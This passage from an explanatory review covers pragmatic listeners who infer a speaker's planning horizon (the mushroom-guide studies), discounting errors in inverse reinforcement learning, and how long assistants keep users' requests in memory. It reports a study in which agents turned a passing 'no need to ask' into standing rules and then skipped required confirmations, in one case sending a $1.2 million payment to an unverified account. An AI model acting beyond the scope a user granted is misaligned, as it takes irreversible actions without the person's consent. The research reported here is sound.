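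When the tourist knew the guide's horizon, reasoning about why the guide said something helped, and it helped most with short-sighted guides. Such guides aren't trying to say anything of general use, so a literal tourist, who ignores the guide's reasons, learns little from them. But when the tourist assumed a longer horizon than the guide's, the tourist generalised too far and did worse than the literal one.

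The settings of this simulation made the error more harmful. The guide chose messages with β = 10, so the tourist treated every choice of words as nearly deliberate. In the worked example, with an assumed horizon of 4, setting β to 10 raises the tourist's belief that green is worthless, after hearing the instruction, from 69% to 94%. The workshop version also leaves out the division by H, which makes a guide with a longer horizon seem even more careful and raises that belief to more than 99.99%. The real simulation had a larger menu and many more possible sets of weights, so these figures show only the direction of the settings' effect.

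The researchers report one form of mismatch but not the reverse, in which a far-sighted guide's tourist assumes H = 1. The speakers in their test also followed the model exactly, which people don't. With messages from the human guides and β = 3, listeners with a fixed horizon did better than the literal listener, whether they assumed H = 1 or H = 4. A wrong horizon can make pragmatic reasoning worse than literal interpretation, but it doesn't always.

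### Wrong discounting in inverse reinforcement learning

Researchers have studied a related mistake in inverse reinforcement learning, where a system infers what someone values from their actions. A *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1 usually represents the planning horizon. A reward t steps away has γᵗ times the weight of an immediate one, so a smaller γ means a shorter horizon. A reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight at γ = 0.9 and about 0.1% at γ = 0.5.

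In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two sets of rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the two rank every possible way of behaving in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and close to 0.5 for almost any two chosen independently. Skalse and Abate prove that if the system assumes a discount factor that differs at all from the person's, it can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the rewards it infers and the person's actual rewards, however much behaviour it observes.

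Their proof relies on the fact that rewards can move between earlier and later steps without changing what a person does. Suppose a walker can go straight home or go by way of a viewpoint. Add 90 points to the first leg of the detour and take 100 from the second. For a walker with γ = 0.9, the change is 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so the walker behaves as before. An observer who assumes γ = 0.89 calculates a change of 90 − 89 = 1 point in favour of the detour. If the amounts are 9,000 and 10,000 instead, the observer calculates a change of 100 points, though the change for the walker is still 0.

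Two walkers whose rewards differ in this way will take the same route, so the observer will reach the same conclusion about both. But their values are far apart when measured with the observer's discount factor, so that conclusion can't be close to the truth about both walkers.

This is a worst-case result, so a single bad pair of rewards is enough to establish it, even if nobody's values include a gain of 9,000 followed immediately by a loss of 10,000. Skalse and Abate accept that an observer might avoid the problem by ruling out such rewards in advance, though the observer would have to be sure that the true rewards were not among them.

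In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful result under different assumptions. They first show that when actions can vary continuously, a very small error in the model of the person can produce an error in the inferred reward of more than half the largest possible size. Their example is a person who departs from the model at exactly the actions the system happens to observe, which they consider unlikely in practice.

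Their positive result requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the value of something makes an action less attractive, raising it further mustn't make the action attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Under this condition, the expected error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Hong and colleagues report that small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the inferred reward in their experiments with gridworlds and a spacecraft-landing game.

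Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues leave it largely unclear when the condition holds. The two papers also differ in how much they assume behaviour can reveal. Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of rewards fits the data best, but two very different sets fit the walkers' behaviour equally well. The proofs are therefore compatible, and the practical question is whether people's values are ambiguous in this way.

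### How much of this applies to messages

The theorem about discount factors excludes worlds in which actions don't affect what comes next, and the mushroom patches are such a world. Someone picking mushrooms for themselves takes the best one in view whether or not they care about the next patch. An observer could be completely wrong about the picker's discount factor and still learn the right values from their picks.

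One message affects several choices, so the guide's horizon influences what the guide says, even though it wouldn't influence what the guide picks. But the error is more limited than in the walkers' case. The same six feature values determine the reward at every patch, and each must lie between −2 and +2, so the tourist can't explain a message by shifting thousands of points from later patches to this one. The mushroom model already includes the kind of restriction that Skalse and Abate suggest might help.

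The positive result seems to fit messages better. In the mushroom model, a message's usefulness is linear in the value of each feature because the literal tourist's choices don't depend on the true weights, so the softmax rule is log-concave. The strong version fails at H = 1 when the patch contains nothing green, since the message then carries no information about green. With a longer horizon and the full range of descriptions, every difference between features that matters for choosing affects what the guide says.

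Errors should therefore grow gradually as the assumed horizon moves away from the true one. In the worked example, for instance, the false belief about green rises from 50% to 56%, 69% and 81%. This is encouraging for a designer who can estimate the horizon roughly, but the walkers' problem can return in tasks where a message starts a long chain of dependent steps.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that with unlimited data, a system can assume the wrong β for a noisily rational person and still recover the right ranking of behaviours. But a tourist who hears one message has very little data, and in the worked example the assumed β makes the difference between 69% and 94%.

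A designer with little data may have a reason to assume a horizon that is too short. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that a horizon shorter than the expert's leads to poor plans, but a longer one lets the system fit more complicated explanations to a few demonstrations, which makes its estimate of the reward worse. The system therefore imitates the expert best with a horizon somewhere in between. The listener who assumes a long horizon faces a similar danger, because it draws conclusions about every feature from a single sentence. However, the goal in that paper is to act like the expert, and a system can do that while misjudging what the expert values.

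Observing several people with the same values but different horizons can help an AI separate values from horizons. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies experts who share one reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. It reports that one can work out both the rewards and the discount factors in many applications. For messages, the equivalent would be a group of guides who agree about mushrooms but whose tourists are on trips of different lengths. But a personal assistant usually has only one user, whose values nobody else exactly shares.

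People may not discount in this regular way. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies *hyperbolic* discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt). Behavioural research suggests that this describes people better. In the paper's example, with k = 1, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16 and enjoying the benefits has a reward of 30. Beforehand, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys the membership. At the gym door, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home.

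An observer who assumes steady discounting might conclude that this person likes owning memberships. Skalse and Abate prove that when people discount non-exponentially, their behaviour alone generally doesn't reveal enough to identify the best course of action for them. Their result covers someone who counts the next n steps fully and ignores the rest, which is close to how the mushroom guide treats patches. But it concerns only actions. The person at the gym door could say "I want to be fit but I hate exercising", which an observer couldn't learn from watching them walk home, however many times they did it.

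### Requests that last too long or not long enough

Language-model assistants face the same problem whenever they carry information from one request to the next. For example, a user about to board a plane might ask for a two-sentence answer. If the assistant saves this as a standing preference, the user will get two-sentence answers for weeks. The same user might mention a peanut allergy while asking for a recipe. If the assistant applies this only to that recipe, it may suggest a dish containing peanuts the following week.

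Stephan and colleagues studied the first kind of mistake in *RLVF* (2024), using models that are now old. They found that a model given feedback meant for one context, such as avoiding emojis in emails to a boss, tended to apply it in others. To counter this, they trained the model on examples of where the feedback should and shouldn't apply. This is only indirect evidence about horizons, because the models were told where the feedback applied and didn't have to guess.

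In the mushroom model, the literal tourist makes a similar mistake with instructions. The tourist is told once to take the spotted red mushroom, then takes one at every later patch that has it, even when a spotted green mushroom there is worth three times as much. An assistant can therefore turn a passing request into a rule without reasoning about the user's motives, and it would avoid this by assuming a short horizon.

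Errors are harder to notice when an assistant infers something from what a user didn't mention. Suppose a user asks for a quiet restaurant near the office for a client dinner and doesn't mention price. An assistant that treats the request as a guide to the user's tastes may conclude that price doesn't matter to them. But the employer may be paying that evening, and the user may care a great deal about price on other nights. The assistant then holds a belief about something the user never said, with no saved sentence that the user could find and delete.

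Whether an assistant should save a request depends partly on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose the request is a standing preference with probability p, and saving it improves each later conversation by b if it is one and worsens it by c if it isn't. Saving is worthwhile if p · b > (1 − p) · c, or equivalently p > c/(b + c). If a wrong memory does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should be more than 75% sure before saving. The number of later conversations multiplies both sides and cancels out, so expecting to know the user for years makes the decision matter more but doesn't change the threshold.

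That calculation assumes that the user never corrects the assistant. If the assistant forgets that a user prefers short answers, the user can see the problem and ask again in one sentence. If it keeps giving short answers because of a request the user made weeks ago at an airport, the user may not know why. This favours a high threshold for preferences about style. An allergy is different, because forgetting it may harm the user before they can correct the assistant. An assistant can also ask whether a request is meant to last, which the tourist in the mushroom model can't do.

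Estimating the horizon doesn't resolve every conflict between requests. Suppose a person asks an assistant on Sunday to stop them ordering takeaway, then on Friday asks it to order a pizza. Sunday's request has the longer horizon, so an assistant that looks for lasting values would give it more weight. But a hyperbolic discounter can mean both requests, just as the person at the gym really did want both the membership and to go home. If the assistant refuses to order the pizza, it has decided which of the person's preferences should count, and it can't tell whether that decision is right from the horizons of the two requests.

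## Inferring the horizon from the message

A message gives the listener some evidence of how far ahead the speaker was planning, so the listener doesn't have to assume a horizon before interpreting it. A guide thinking only of the present patch tends to give instructions, while one thinking of several patches tends to describe features. Sumers and colleagues use this in their *latent-horizon listener*, which infers the guide's hidden ("latent") horizon together with the guide's values.

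### Adding up over the horizons

The tourist starts with a probability P(w) for each set of reward weights and a probability P(H) for each horizon. In their simulations, Sumers and colleagues used horizons of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10, all equally likely. Six features with five possible weights each give 15,625 sets of weights, so there are 93,750 combinations of weights and horizon.

For each pair, the tourist calculates how likely a guide with those weights and that horizon would be to send this message at this patch, using the same speaker formula as before. The tourist multiplies the answer by the starting probabilities of the weights and the horizon, then adds up the results for all the horizons that share the same weights:

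L₁(w | s, u) ∝ Σ S₁(u | w, s, H) · P(H) · P(w), adding over all values of H

Scaling these totals to sum to 1 gives the tourist's new beliefs about the weights. Adding over the weights instead gives beliefs about the horizon, but the tourist never has to decide which horizon is right. The latent-horizon tourist's conclusion is a weighted average of the conclusions that fixed-horizon tourists would draw from the message, and the horizons that make the message most likely count most.

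### The green mushrooms again

The earlier example had a patch of spotted red (+1), striped red (−1) and solid blue (−2) mushrooms, and a tourist who knew every value except green's, which was equally likely to be +2 or 0. Suppose that H = 1 and H = 4 are also equally likely. The table shows how often each kind of guide would send each of the three messages. All the figures for this example were calculated from the published formulas, and Sumers and colleagues don't report them.

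| Message | H = 1, whatever green is worth | H = 4, green is +2 | H = 4, green is 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Take the spotted red one" | 66% | 18% | 41% |
| "Spotted is worth +1" | 33% | 30% | 48% |
| "Green is worth +2" | 0.4% | 52% | 12% |

There are four equally likely cases, two of which have H = 1. If the guide gives the instruction, the four likelihoods are 66, 66, 18 and 41, which add up to 191. The two cases with H = 1 make up 132 of that, so the tourist is 69% sure that the guide was thinking only of this patch. The two cases in which green is worthless make up 66 + 41 = 107, so the tourist is 56% sure that green is worthless. A tourist who assumed H = 4 would have been 69% sure that green is worthless.

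If the guide says "green is worth +2", the likelihoods are 0.4, 0.4, 52 and 12. The tourist becomes 99% sure that H = 4 and 81% sure that green is worth +2, which is as sure of green's value as a tourist who assumed H = 4 would be. The latent-horizon tourist therefore still learns the truth from the description, while avoiding most of the false inference from the instruction.

"Spotted is worth +1" is a weaker clue. It raises the probability of H = 4 only to 54%, because both kinds of guide say it often, and it leaves the tourist 56% sure that green is worthless. So in this small example, the choice of feature reveals more about the horizon than the choice between an instruction and a description. Sumers and colleagues found a clearer split with their full set of messages. An instruction to take the spotted red mushroom suggested a short horizon, and "spotted is worth +1" suggested one above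 1.

A tourist's starting beliefs about the horizon matter more for some messages than for others. A tourist who starts out 90% sure that guides have H = 4 will be 66% sure that green is worthless after hearing the instruction, and so will be nearly as wrong as one who simply assumes H = 4. But a tourist who starts out 90% sure that guides have H = 1 will still be 78% sure that green is worth +2 after being told so, because a guide with H = 1 would almost never mention green at this patch.

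Repetition also helps if the tourist assumes that the guide's horizon stays the same. After three instructions at patches like this one, a tourist who assumes H = 4 is 92% sure that green is worthless. The latent-horizon tourist becomes 89% sure that the guide is short-sighted, and the false belief about green falls slightly, to 55%. If the tourist infers the horizon afresh each time, the false belief grows to 67%. An assistant that keeps track of how a particular user talks can therefore do better than one that starts again with every request.

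In their workshop paper, Sumers and colleagues ran the corresponding simulation over all 84 patches. Inferring the horizon led to more cautious conclusions than knowing it, but it avoided the losses that came from assuming too long a horizon.

### Five listeners and 2,772 messages

Simulated guides follow the model exactly, so the more important test used messages that 99 people wrote as mushroom guides. Sumers and colleagues gave each message to five listeners and calculated what each listener would earn at an average unseen patch. In a second test, shown in the right-hand column, each listener also learned from its own picks.

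| Listener | Average reward at unseen patches | Regret after 25 choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No message | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Knows H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Of the four pragmatic listeners, the one who assumed H = 1 earned the least, although the simulation had shown the risk of assuming too long a horizon. Every guide in that simulation had H = 1, so a tourist could go wrong only by reading too much into a message. In the experiment, about two thirds of the messages came from guides whose tourists had two or four patches to visit, and a listener who assumed H = 1 missed much of what those guides were trying to teach. The score also excludes the patch in view, where assuming H = 1 does the least harm. If most guides had been short-sighted, the listener who assumed H = 1 could well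 have earned more than one who assumed a longer horizon.

Inferring the horizon beat knowing it, which is more surprising. The researchers had set the horizon themselves, so the listener who knew it had strictly more information. Sumers and colleagues explain the result by noting that participants didn't follow the model perfectly. Suppose a guide who likes giving commands tells a tourist with four patches ahead to take the spotted red mushroom. The listener who knows that H = 4 has to assume the guide chose this message to prepare the tourist for all four patches, and draws conclusions about everything the guide left out. The latent-horizon listener can treat the guide as short-sighted. This is wrong about the number of patches ahead, but it better describes how much the guide considered the later ones.

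This advantage is small and depends on how noisy the listener assumes guides to be. The average difference was 0.011 points per patch. Sumers and colleagues report that it was statistically significant, but this test also treated each person's 28 messages as independent. They also chose β = 3 because it gave the best results for these two listeners on the same messages. At β = 1, the listener who knew the horizon scored higher, with 0.87 against 0.85. At β = 2, their scores were equal to two decimal places, and from β = 4 upwards the latent-horizon listener led by about 0.02. The safer conclusion is that not knowing the horizon barely lowered the listener's score in this experiment.

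The choice of β may also favour both of them over the listener who assumed H = 4, since Sumers and colleagues didn't look for the value that worked best for that listener. The H = 4 listener trailed the latent-horizon listener by only 0.026.

### Gains on instructions, losses on descriptions

The averages combine two kinds of message with different results. The latent-horizon listener earned 0.42 more per patch than the literal listener on the 1,203 instructions, but 0.07 less on the 1,569 descriptions.

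The gain on instructions arises because a literal listener can use an instruction only where the named mushroom grows. The loss on descriptions arises largely because the listener allows for exaggeration, although the guides nearly always told the truth.

The simulated listener also draws inferences from what the speaker leaves out. On hearing "green is worth +2", it infers that no texture is likely to be worth as much as +2 or as little as −2. That happens to be right in this world, but the same reasoning after "spotted is worth +1" would lead it to underrate the colours.

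These figures suggest that a listener who inferred the horizon from instructions but took descriptions at face value would have kept the gain and avoided the loss. Calculating from the published averages, this listener would have earned about 0.97 per patch, more than any of the five that Sumers and colleagues tested. This depends on guides being as truthful as these were. The figures also imply that most of the benefit in this experiment came from working out the reasons behind instructions, and that elaborate reasoning about plain descriptions of what someone values did more harm than good.

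### When the tourist can also taste the mushrooms

The reward figures are for a tourist who learns nothing after the message, so Sumers and colleagues also tested one who makes 25 choices and finds out roughly how good each mushroom was. They measured *regret*, the total reward lost over the 25 choices compared with always taking the best mushroom in view. A tourist who always picked at random would have a regret of about 44.

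The tourist learns by *Thompson sampling*. At each patch, the tourist draws one set of weights at random from their current beliefs, acts as if that set were correct, and updates those beliefs after seeing the reward. The draws vary a lot at first, so the tourist tries different things, but they settle near the true weights as evidence builds up. To include a message, the researchers had the tourist draw at least 100 candidate sets of weights and favour those that the message made more probable. They ran this five times for each message, or 13,860 times per listener.

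With no message, regret was 12.14. The literal listener cut this to 10.23, and the best pragmatic listener to 9.42. So about 70% of the largest improvement came from having a message, and the rest from thinking about why the guide had sent it.

The literal listener's result also reflects how rigidly it follows the instruction. It takes the named mushroom wherever it finds it, and most instructions named something other than the spotted green one. A tourist told to take solid green mushrooms will keep taking them even after learning from experience that spotted green ones are probably better. A literal listener that treated the instruction as advice for only the first few patches would presumably have done better.

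The tourist who knew the horizon had lower regret than the one who inferred it (9.42 versus 9.55). Sumers and colleagues think this is probably because inferring the horizon leaves the tourist less certain about the weights. That uncertainty does no harm in the reward test, because the tourist acts on the average value of each feature. A tourist who is sure that green is worth +1 will choose the same way as one who thinks it equally likely to be worth 0 or +2. With Thompson sampling, however, the second tourist will sometimes draw 0 and pass over a good green mushroom.

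The difference is again small (p = .03), as is the latent-horizon listener's lead over the one who assumed H = 4. But the reversal matters to a designer, because a system that acts on its best guess loses little by being unsure of the horizon, while one that experiments to resolve its uncertainty may make more mistakes as it does so.

### Other reasons for giving a command

All of this depends on the horizon being an important cause of what people say. It was in the experiment, because the researchers held most other causes fixed by giving every guide the same three-mushroom patches, the same knowledge of the values, and menus of similar length. Outside the experiment these things vary, and several of them can lead a person to give or avoid a command regardless of the horizon.

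Simulated speakers used more instructions as the number of options in a patch grew. A listener who can see the patch can allow for this. An assistant that books hotels often can't tell whether the user has looked at three hotels or thirty, so it can't tell how hard it would have been to find a good description.

Effort also matters in conversation, where speakers don't have a menu that makes every message equally easy to give. Saying "Book the 9:40" is much quicker than explaining how they weigh price against sleep.

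Habit can override the horizon. Six of the 99 guides used only one kind of message, so their itineraries couldn't be inferred from it. Limited knowledge can also override the horizon. In the chat game, teachers who couldn't see the objects' features had to point to particular objects. People also adapt their messages to what they think the listener can handle. Someone who has found that an assistant ignores general advice will go back to giving it orders, even when leaving it alone for a week.

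Polite speakers often use a description in place of a command, even when they have a short horizon. A person who says "it's chilly in here" may only want a window closed now, but a listener who has learned that descriptions come from speakers with long horizons might conclude that this person likes warm rooms in general. Commands can also have long horizons, as in standing instruction files for coding agents, which are full of commands that their authors mean to last.

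The two kinds of mistake differ in how much harm they do. If a far-sighted guide gives commands from habit, the latent-horizon listener wrongly infers a short horizon and learns less than it could have. If a short-sighted speaker uses a description out of politeness, the listener may apply a passing wish to every later choice. A designer worried mainly about the second mistake could give the listener a strong initial belief that speakers have short horizons, but the listener would then need clearer evidence to learn anything lasting.

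### Adding more causes to the model

One reply is to add the missing causes to the speaker model. Sumers and colleagues suggest adding a preference for truth, which would address the loss on descriptions. The flight-booking model by Lin and colleagues already assumes that speakers try both to get the right action and to describe what they value. A listener could infer the balance between these two aims for each message, as the latent-horizon listener infers H. A model could treat habit, effort and politeness in the same way.

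Each additional possible cause makes a single message weaker evidence for the others. Suppose guides in the green-mushroom example give the instruction out of pure habit half the time, and the tourist knows this. The instruction then raises the probability of H = 1 to only 56%, instead of 69%. The tourist is right to be this cautious but learns almost nothing, since the belief that green is worthless rises only from 50% to 52%.

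A richer model therefore needs more data about each speaker. Over many conversations, an assistant could learn that one user always gives orders and another always hints. It could then notice when either user does something different, which would be a much better sign of the horizon than the form of one message. It is uncertain whether the extra complexity would help, and a comparable mixture model failed when Milli and Dragan tried it on demonstrations.

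### "Tonight" and "usually"

People often say how long a request should last, and recent designs for assistants look for such words. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a voice assistant that distinguishes "I usually spend forty dollars" from "only sixty tonight". It saves the first in a lasting profile and keeps the second with tonight's task. Before it saves anything, a separate step scores whether the speaker is explicitly stating a lasting fact or asking the assistant to remember one, and the score must meet a threshold of 0.8. If that score is a reliable probability, the threshold suits a designer who thinks a wrong memory does four times as much harm as a right one does good.

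Other systems allow for instructions that apply beyond the current task but not to every future one. *MindMemOS* (2026) sorts users' corrections into temporary, scenario-specific and long-term ones, and stores the scenario-specific ones with the conditions under which they apply. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for coding agents that discards instructions meant for one task and works out where the rest apply, for example in every project or only in the current one. If the system can't work out where a rule applies, it leaves the rule inactive.

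A single number can't fully describe the horizon in this middle category, because a request can cover many future choices of one kind and none of another. A user who wants quiet restaurants for client dinners may want them for the next ten years, but not for a birthday party next week. In the mushroom model, the tourist would have to infer which patches the guide had in mind as well as how many, but the model assumes that later patches come from all 84 alike.

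It isn't yet clear how well these systems judge scope. Zhou and colleagues report that agents using TellOnce broke fewer of the user's preferences than agents using rival memory systems, across all three models and both benchmarks they tested. But the users were simulated, and the measure counts lasting preferences that an agent failed to follow. It doesn't show how often the system mistook a passing request for a lasting one.

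That mistake is common enough that *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark for agent memory, gives it its own label. In its example, a user asks once for a piece of code in ANSI C, an older standard version of C, and the assistant then records that the user prefers C examples in that form.

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) measured the mistake directly in *The Memory Trap*. (Thomas Griffiths worked on both this paper and the mushroom experiment.) The researchers had agents do small coding tasks, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent then wrote a note for future sessions. Across five Claude models, 69% to 94% of the notes stated a standing rule. Language-model raters judged 93% of the notes to be broader than what the user had said.

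Stating the scope plainly didn't prevent this. In another condition the user said "you should prioritize speed here", and only 32 of 575 notes tied the request to the task. GPT-5.6 wrote narrower notes, and 15% of them contained a standing rule about confirmation. But the agents were told to keep notes about the user that would help in future sessions, which may have encouraged them to look for lasting information about the user in a conversation that contained none.

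The notes then changed what agents did in simulated tasks with far more at stake. One agent sent a payment run of about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without a needed confirmation less than 1% of the time when it had no note, and about 80% of the time when it had one. The effect was much weaker in some newer models, and Claude Fable 5 with a note skipped the confirmation about 5% of the time. Liang and colleagues designed the tasks to bring out the problem, so these rates don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

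A latent-horizon listener would have had some protection here, because "go ahead, no need to check with me" is an instruction, which suggests a short horizon. But making the right inference when writing the note may not be enough, because the agent also has to respect the request's scope when it acts. When Sonnet 4.6 had the full transcript of the chore and no note, it skipped confirmation in about a third of the later tasks. Even notes that raters judged to be narrow led to unsafe actions nearly as often as the broadest ones.

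### Asking whether a request is meant to last

An assistant can also ask "just for tonight, or always?", which neither the mushroom tourist nor the latent-horizon listener can do. A short, truthful answer would tell the assistant the speaker's horizon, which it cannot settle by reasoning about one message.

The earlier rule for saving a request shows when a question is worth the trouble. A request is a standing one with probability p, and in each later conversation a correct memory gains b while a wrong one costs c. Without asking, the assistant makes its best guess, and over n later conversations it loses on average n times the smaller of p · b and (1 − p) · c. If the user always knows the answer, asking removes that loss. It is therefore worthwhile when

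n · min(p · b, (1 − p) · c) > k

where k is the cost of annoying the user with the question. Take b = 1, c = 3 and k = 2. If the assistant thinks the request equally likely to be passing or lasting, asking pays once it expects more than four later conversations. If it is already 95% sure that the request is meant to last, it needs more than 13. Unlike in the earlier rule, the number of conversations matters here, because the user bears the cost of the question only once.

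Current agents seldom ask about the future unprompted. In *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), Wu, Zou and colleagues gave simulated users 284 standing preferences that they didn't volunteer, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. Eight agents helped these users with everyday tasks and could ask them questions. The agents then faced tasks that depended on the hidden preferences when the users were away. They got 15% to 24% of these right, compared with 83% to 97% when told the relevant preference. The low scores are partly by design, since the researchers kept only tasks that an agent would tend to get wrong without knowing the preference.

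Encouraging the agents to ask made little difference. Six of the eight still asked about a standing preference at most once every seven sessions. When the researchers told them to ask once per session, seven did, but only 6% to 10% of their questions were about one of the user's hidden preferences. No prompt closed more than about a sixth of the gap.

Asking about the scope of a stated preference should be easier. The agents in that study had to guess which unspoken preference might matter later, while an assistant that has just heard "nothing over sixty dollars" already knows what to ask about. Wu and colleagues found that agents rarely ask questions and choose poor ones, but they didn't test how well agents ask about a preference the user has just stated.

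An assistant that asks as soon as it hears a request reaches the user while they remember what they meant, but it will ask about many things that never come up again. Liang and colleagues propose asking later, before the agent acts on a remembered preference in a way it can't undo. The agent then asks fewer questions, each when the answer matters. But it must wait if the user is away, and a person who has left an assistant to work alone for a week may have done so to avoid being asked.

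## Whether it is safer to assume that people are not teaching

An assistant that can't ask what a person meant needs a default assumption. Milli and Dragan argue that when a robot can't tell whether a person is teaching it or just doing the task, it is safer to assume the person is just doing the task. They support this with a proof and a test on human data, but in the mushroom experiment a literal reading of what people said did worst.

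### Four pairs and a short proof

In Milli and Dragan's account, a *literal* person tries only to do the task well, and a literal robot infers the person's values by assuming this. A *pedagogic* person acts to teach the literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes that the person is doing so.

In their example, a robot watches someone walk and has to work out whether walking on the grass is acceptable, as walking on the pavement always is. If the grass is fine, a literal person, who is only walking, uses it half the time, while a pedagogic person always uses it to teach the robot that it's allowed. If the robot starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the grass is off limits and then sees the person keep to the pavement, its conclusion depends on which kind of person it assumes it is watching. It becomes two-thirds sure that the grass is off limits if it assumes the person is literal,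 and certain if it assumes the person is pedagogic. That certainty is unjustified if the person was only walking, but a robot that assumes a literal person will be less sure than it should be if the person was teaching.

To compare these mistakes, Milli and Dragan treat the person and the robot as partners in a game with a shared payoff, U(H, R). The payoff can be the reward the robot goes on to earn or the accuracy of its inference. H₀ and R₀ are the literal person and robot, and H₁ and R₁ are the pedagogic ones. The proof has two premises. Each robot responds to its own model of the person as well as any robot could, and the pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal person does. Then:

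1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to H₁.
2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ improves on H₀ when the robot is R₀.
3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

So a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with someone who isn't teaching. The premise about people is easy to satisfy, since they can be irrational in any way that doesn't make their teaching worse than no teaching. The premise about robots is harder to satisfy, because a robot can respond best to a person only if its model of that person is right.

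The ranking is easy to over-read, because the two mismatched pairs contain different people as well as different robots, and a designer chooses only the robot. Milli and Dragan give no payoffs for the grass example, but suppose that crossing the grass earns the robot 3 points if the grass is fine and costs 1 point if it isn't. The literal robot then crosses even after seeing the person keep to the pavement, because a one-third chance of 3 points outweighs a two-thirds chance of losing 1. The pedagogic robot crosses only if the person did. Their average payoffs are:

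| | Person is teaching | Person is just walking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Pedagogic robot** | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| **Literal robot** | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These payoffs follow the ranking, and the literal robot has the better worst case. But misreading a teacher lowers the payoff by 0.50 here, while misreading a walker lowers it by only 0.25, so the pedagogic robot has the higher average payoff once more than a third of people are teaching. The proof supports the literal default for a designer who wants to avoid the worst outcome, but one who knows roughly how often people teach could reasonably choose the pedagogic robot.

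### The gridworld demonstrations, read by two robots

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on gridworld demonstrations from an experiment by Ho and colleagues, which had 60 participants and eight possible sets of rewards. Each robot started with equal probabilities for the eight sets, updated them after a demonstration and chose the most probable set. Its score was how often it chose correctly. In the model of a teacher, a person earned the usual points for each move plus a bonus for any increase in the probability that the literal robot assigned to the true rewards.

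As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with the "Do" group, who were just playing, than the literal robot did with the "Show" group, who were trying to teach. The pedagogic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one with the Show group, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that assuming people were teaching didn't help, even when they were.

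This result goes further than the proof and conflicts with its first line, which can be false only if the robot's model of teachers is wrong. The pedagogic robot did do better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly.

Milli and Dragan therefore looked at how the real teachers differed from the model. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the Do group, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the Show group. When they simulated a Show group in which 70% taught and the rest just did the task, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

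They also tried a model in which each person switches between teaching and doing from one move to the next. An even mixture fit the Show group best. If everyone had mixed the two evenly, the pedagogic robot would still have been right 97% of the time. With each person's own best-fitting mixture, its accuracy again fell to 90%, so differences between people lowered accuracy more than the mixing itself did.

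Even so, a pedagogic robot with 90% accuracy would have beaten the literal one, so the mixture of teachers and non-teachers doesn't explain the result. Milli and Dragan acknowledge this and conclude that people also departed from the model in other, unidentified ways. They favour the literal robot in practice because it was more robust to these departures. The evidence comes from one task and one model of teaching.

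### When a better prediction gives a worse inference

Giving the pedagogic robot the mixture model didn't help when Milli and Dragan tried it, even though that model predicted the Show group's moves far better than either pure model. They use a small example to show how a model can predict behaviour better and yet infer values worse. The same point can be made with an example about mushroom guides.

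Suppose a listener wants to know whether a guide cares about texture or colour, and thinks the two equally likely. Nine guides speak:

| | "Spots are good" | "Take that one" | "Green is good" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Three who care about texture** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Six who care about colour** | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Model A matches these frequencies exactly. Model B matches them for the texture guides but reverses them for the colour guides, predicting "take that one" two-thirds of the time and "green is good" one-third. Model A gives the nine messages a probability of (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, four times Model B's (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵.

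Both models identify the guide correctly from either description, so only the three guides who say "take that one" matter for the inference. Model A treats this message as equally likely from either kind of guide, so the probability it gives to the truth about all three is (1/2)³ = 1/8, or 0.125. Model B treats the message as twice as likely to come from a colour guide, which gives 1/3 × (2/3)² = 4/27, or about 0.148. The worse predictor makes the better inference. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, which would reverse the conclusion, but its own tables give 4/27.)

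The example depends on the listener starting with a wrong belief. Two-thirds of these guides care about colour, but the listener assumes that half do, and Model B's mistake happens to offset that error. If the listener started with the right proportion, Model A would score 4/27 (about 0.148) and Model B 16/125 (0.128), so the better predictor would also make the better inference. Milli and Dragan claim only that such cases exist, which is true, but the example doesn't show that the same thing happened in the gridworld. A simpler possibility is that the mixture model predicted details of people's routes that had little to do with which colours were safe.

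### Why the mushroom messages point the other way

With the mushroom guides' messages, the literal listener earned less than all four pragmatic listeners. Sumers and colleagues cite Milli and Dragan's advice and include a listener that assumes H = 1 as a cautious option, but it earned less than the listener that assumed H = 4.

Much of the conflict between the two studies comes from their different uses of "literal". Milli and Dragan's literal robot infers a person's values from their actions. The literal tourist makes no such inference and picks at random wherever the named mushroom is missing. Picking at random isn't the best response to any sensible model of a guide, so the proof doesn't cover the literal tourist.

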